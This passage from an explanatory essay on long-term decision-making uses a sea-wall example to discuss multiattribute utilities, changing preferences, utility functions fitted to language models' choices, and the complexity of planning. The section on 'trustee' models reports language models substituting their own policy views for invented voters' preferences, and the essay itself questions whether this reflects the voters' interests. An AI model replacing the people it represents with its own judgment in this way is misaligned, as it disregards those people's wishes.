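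Other values violate utility independence. Suppose one attribute is how many people live on the low ground and another is the condition of the wall. The council wants more people to live there if the wall is sound, and fewer if it is failing. Its preferences between gambles on the number of residents therefore reverse when the wall's condition changes, and neither form can represent them.

The council can solve this problem by merging the two attributes into one with 25 levels. If this combined attribute and the other eight satisfy additive independence, the council needs 23 gambles for the combined scale, 24 for the other scales and 8 for the weights, or 55 in total. So a few interactions add little work, as long as the council knows which attributes interact. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, which introduced utility independence in 1971, also discusses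 using these forms as approximations when their assumptions fail.

### Utilities that change with the people

A gamble can measure only the preferences of the person who answers it. Keeney notes in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* that environmental decisions usually affect several groups with very different preferences. When a decision's effects last two centuries, some of these groups do not exist yet, and the people who do exist will change.

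The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot evaluate some experiences in advance. One of her examples is becoming a parent. People can learn what this is like only by having a first child, which may also change what they care about. Someone whose family has always lived by the harbour might be in a similar position if the town offers them a house inland. They can answer a standard gamble about moving, but their answer may not reflect what moving would be like or what they would value afterwards.

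In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposed that a person facing such a choice should use a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. The table applies his proposal to a harbour resident. The future self in each row is the one who would exist if the resident chose that option.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Equal weights | Past self ignored |
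|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay by the harbour | 90 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Move inland | 20 | 50 | 95 | 55 | 72.5 |

With equal weights, the resident should stay, but if the past self has no weight, the resident should move. Expected utility theory does not supply the weights. It also does not show that a 95 for the future self means as much as a 95 for the past self, which is the same problem as comparing Ana's utilities with Ben's.

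Averaging has another drawback when a choice shapes the people who will judge it. If the council lets the marsh disappear, residents who grow up without it may not miss it and may give their town a 95. The plan then scores well partly because it changed the residents' standards. That seems a poor reason to choose it, though it is hard to say exactly when a change of taste should count.

The residents of 2226 will be different people from those alive today, so the council would have to add up utilities across people, not just within one life. It cannot interview those residents, but it can treat their values as uncertain. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that they will value a restored marsh at 80 and a 30% chance that they will value it at 10, its expected value to them is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59. This calculation fits easily within expected utility theory, but nobody has much evidence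 for the 70%.

Smart and colleagues criticise AI alignment research for neglecting such changes. They say utility maximisation treats behaviour as coming from a "stable set of preferences" and, at the extreme, assumes that preferences hardly vary over time or between cultures. They collected 576 papers that cite four influential papers on training AI with human feedback, and analysed 94 that were substantially about values. Of these, 87% used utility maximisation in some form, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 53% treated values as static.

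The figure for static values is weak evidence because pairs of readers agreed on that question only 51% of the time, and their scheme counted values as static if a paper did not explain how they change. The figure for utility maximisation is more reliable, with 84% agreement, but Smart and colleagues admit that it is unsurprising, since the training methods in their sample have utility maximisation built in.

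Smart and colleagues criticise the assumption that utilities stay fixed over time. The axioms of expected utility theory don't require this assumption, but people commonly make it when they use the theory, for example by measuring a council's utilities once and then using them for two centuries.

### Fitting utilities to language models

Few people would answer thousands of questions about their preferences, but a language model can. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested how well utility functions fit the choices of 23 language models. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred. The model could answer only "A" or "B", and it answered each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order.

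The answers were not always the same, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a bell-shaped range of utilities, with a mean μ and a spread σ. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.2 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x about 87% of the time. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the method normally uses only about 9,000 of them to find the means and spreads.

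The fitted utilities were tested on pairs of outcomes left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they predicted the preferred outcome 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The utilities generally fit more capable models better, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle.

These results mainly concern the ranking of outcomes that are sure to happen, which requires only completeness and transitivity. Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, some with stated probabilities and others about uncertain events such as elections. They compared the utility of each lottery, as inferred from a model's choices, with the average utility of its possible results. The difference was smaller in more capable models, as expected utility theory would predict if those models came closer to satisfying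 independence.

Completeness is harder to test this way, because a model that could not compare two outcomes would still have to answer "A" or "B". It might split its answers evenly, which would look like indifference, or always choose the same one, which would look like a preference. The small-improvement test would be more informative, because it can distinguish indifference from incompleteness.

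Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple linear formulas to predict the utilities from a model's internal activity. These worked little better than chance in a small model but almost as well as the fitted utilities in a large one. This is some evidence that the utilities describe something in the model as well as fitting its choices, though a network can contain information that doesn't guide what it does. Smart and colleagues ask whether the good fit is surprising, given that developers train these models with methods based on rational choice theory.

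The main limitation for long-term value is that the descriptions are short. A model may rank "the town thrives for two centuries" consistently against 499 other sentences, but the phrase leaves out the marsh, which was enough to reverse the council's choice. A better test would describe the same future in one line and then in several more detailed versions, and check whether the utility of the short description equals the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the detailed ones. The two would also need to match when the added detail concerns the order of events or the reasons for them.

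Mazeika and colleagues separately tested how models choose between sooner and later rewards. The larger models' choices followed hyperbolic discounting more closely than discounting at a constant rate. A utility function that fits a model's choices well today therefore does not guarantee that the model would keep to a long-term plan.

### Scoring policies over thirty years

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, asked language models to judge long-term benefit directly. They used GPT-4o to invent 100 American voters and asked four models how each voter should vote on fifteen policies. Ten policies were contested, such as raising the minimum wage, and five had broad expert support, such as vaccinating schoolchildren.

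As a *delegate*, a model predicted how the voter would vote. As a *trustee*, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for the voter, giving each a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. Fulay and colleagues added up the scores with Samuelson's formula, using α as the discount factor per period. The following example uses invented scores to show how the method might work for a resident voting on the sea wall.

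| | Years 0–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | 15–20 | 20–25 | 25–30 | Total, α = 1 | Total, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 350 | 91.1 |
| No | 60 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 310 | 114.1 |

The trustee votes for the wall if every period counts equally, but against it if each counts half as much as the one before. In another version, the model gave only a short-term and a long-term score, and α was the weight on the short-term score. A high α therefore favours the long term in one version and the short term in the other, which makes the published averages over both versions harder to interpret.

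On the contested policies, trustees that gave more weight to the long term voted more like the model did when it wasn't representing a voter.

| | Agreement with the model's own view, as delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

The change was largest for Republican voters, whose votes agreed with the model's view 19% of the time under delegates and 62% under trustees. On the policies with expert support, trustees mostly moved towards the experts. For example, average support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception because its scores for genetically modified food and tariffs depended on how the policy was worded.

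Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off here between better-informed decisions and respect for what people want. But every model's own view already matched the experts' view on all five of those policies, so a trustee that simply voted according to the model's opinions would also have moved towards the experts. The experiment can't show whether the models had worked out what was good for the voters in the long run or had only replaced the voters' opinions with their own.

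The voters were also invented, as Fulay and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody could tell whether the scores reflected their interests. A score out of 100 is not necessarily a utility. Adding scores assumes that going from 40 to 50 is worth as much as going from 80 to 90, which someone would have to check with gambles. The study shows that a model can produce long-term scores that fit into a formula, but this is very little evidence about what will happen over the next two centuries.

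### Planning when the council can see everything

Suppose the council has its utilities. It must first choose whether to build a wall, and every later council must then decide whether to repair it. A complete plan specifies what to do each year, depending on what has happened by then.

Planning is easiest when the problem is a Markov decision process. Each year, the council sees the town's state and chooses an action. The year's reward and the probabilities of next year's states depend only on that state and action. The council wants the highest expected total reward.

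A town council can find the best plan by working backwards. Suppose a good year is worth 3, a fair year 2 and a poor year 1. In the last year, there is nothing left to plan for. In the year before, if the town is in a fair state, the council can spend 0.5 on repairs, which gives an 80% chance of a good final year and a 20% chance of a fair one. Without repairs, the final year is equally likely to be fair or poor.

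- With repairs, the expected total is 2 − 0.5 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.3.
- Without repairs, it is 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5.

The council should repair the wall, and a fair state with two years left is worth 4.3 however the town got there. The council makes the same calculation for the other states and then moves back another year. With three states and two actions, it needs six calculations a year, so fewer than 1,200 are enough for 200 years, even though the town has about 10⁹⁵ possible histories.

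A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the work of solving it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis explain in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that this is true of fully observed problems with a fixed end, and of endless ones if the planner discounts rewards or minimizes the average cost per step.

The size of the problem here includes a list of every state. A town with ten attributes, each with five levels, has nearly ten million states, and each extra attribute multiplies that number by five. According to *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, if the system is described very compactly, no method can always find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description, so even a short list of attributes can require an enormous amount of computation.

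### Planning when it cannot

The council will not always know the state of the town. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the wall's foundations are cracked. An annual inspection gives a warning for 70% of cracked foundations but also for 20% of sound ones. After a warning, the probability of cracks rises to 28%, and after a clear report it falls to 4%.

The best action now depends on this probability, which depends on every earlier report. If each inspection has two possible results, 200 years of annual inspections can produce 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, different records, and a complete plan has to cover them all.

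Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning with partly observed states is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most experts believe that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems, but nobody has proved it. Even a planner with unlimited time to prepare could probably not carry out the best plan efficiently. Planning without any observations is probably easier, because the plan is a single list of actions instead of a response to every possible record of observations.

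A council might settle for a plan that is nearly the best, but even that can be hard to find. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that for several kinds of partly observed problem, efficient methods cannot, or probably cannot, guarantee a result within a fixed distance of the best. These results concern the hardest cases. Planning for a particular sea wall may be much easier, because a council that inspects it carefully will usually have a good idea of its condition.

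If the future has no end, there may be no general method for finding the best plan. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that no computer program can always determine whether some plan has more than a given chance of success when the planner has only probabilistic information about the state. The proof builds on an earlier result about machines that change state at random as they read a string of symbols. No program can decide, for every such machine, whether some string gives it more than a given chance of ending in a chosen state. A planner who cannot see the state faces the same problem, with actions instead of symbols.

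The later version of the paper, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, also covers discounted rewards. With discounting, though, the difficulty concerns plans whose value is extremely close to the target. If each year is worth between 0 and 1 and the yearly factor is 0.97, everything after year 267 adds less than 0.01 to the total. A program could estimate the best value to within 0.01 by considering only the first 267 years, although the calculation might take far too long.

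Undecidability doesn't affect the sea wall, because two centuries of yearly decisions allow only finitely many plans. But someone who wants the best plan for an endless future and refuses to discount can have a utility function that satisfies every axiom, yet have no general method for finding out which plan has the highest expected utility.

### What feasible planning leaves out

Working backwards was easy because the reward depended only on the current state and action. Utilities over histories don't always have that form. A council that cares about its promises can still use the method if it records them in the state, but this increases the number of states. The table starts with a town that can be in three conditions and covers 200 years.

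| What the council cares about | Most states it needs in any year |
|---|---|
| The town's condition each year | 3 |
| Also whether it has an unkept promise | 6 |
| Also how many poor years there have been | 603 |
| The square root of the total score | 1,203 |
| The exact order of all the years | 2.7 × 10⁹⁵ |

The third row leaves out the promise. The fourth row represents the cautious council that averaged the square roots of its totals. It requires the running total, which can be any whole number from 200 to 600 by the end. These values are easy to plan for even though they depend on the past. Planning becomes impossible in practice only when the council's values depend on so much of the past that it can't summarise the important parts.

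Additive independence also makes the utilities easier to find. If it holds across the 200 years, the council needs 200 gambles for the value of a fair year and 199 for the weights. A council that dislikes relapses cannot make this assumption, so it has to answer more questions and account for more of the past when it plans.

Comparing a few plans is much easier than searching for the best one. Suppose the council has a rule for scoring complete histories from 0 to 100, a computer model of the coast and two detailed plans, one with a wall and one without. It can simulate 10,000 histories under each plan and average their scores. The typical sampling error in each average is at most half a point, however complicated the scoring rule is. The council could therefore care about relapses, promises and the order of every year and still learn which plan is better by its own standards, if its model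 and scoring rule are sound.
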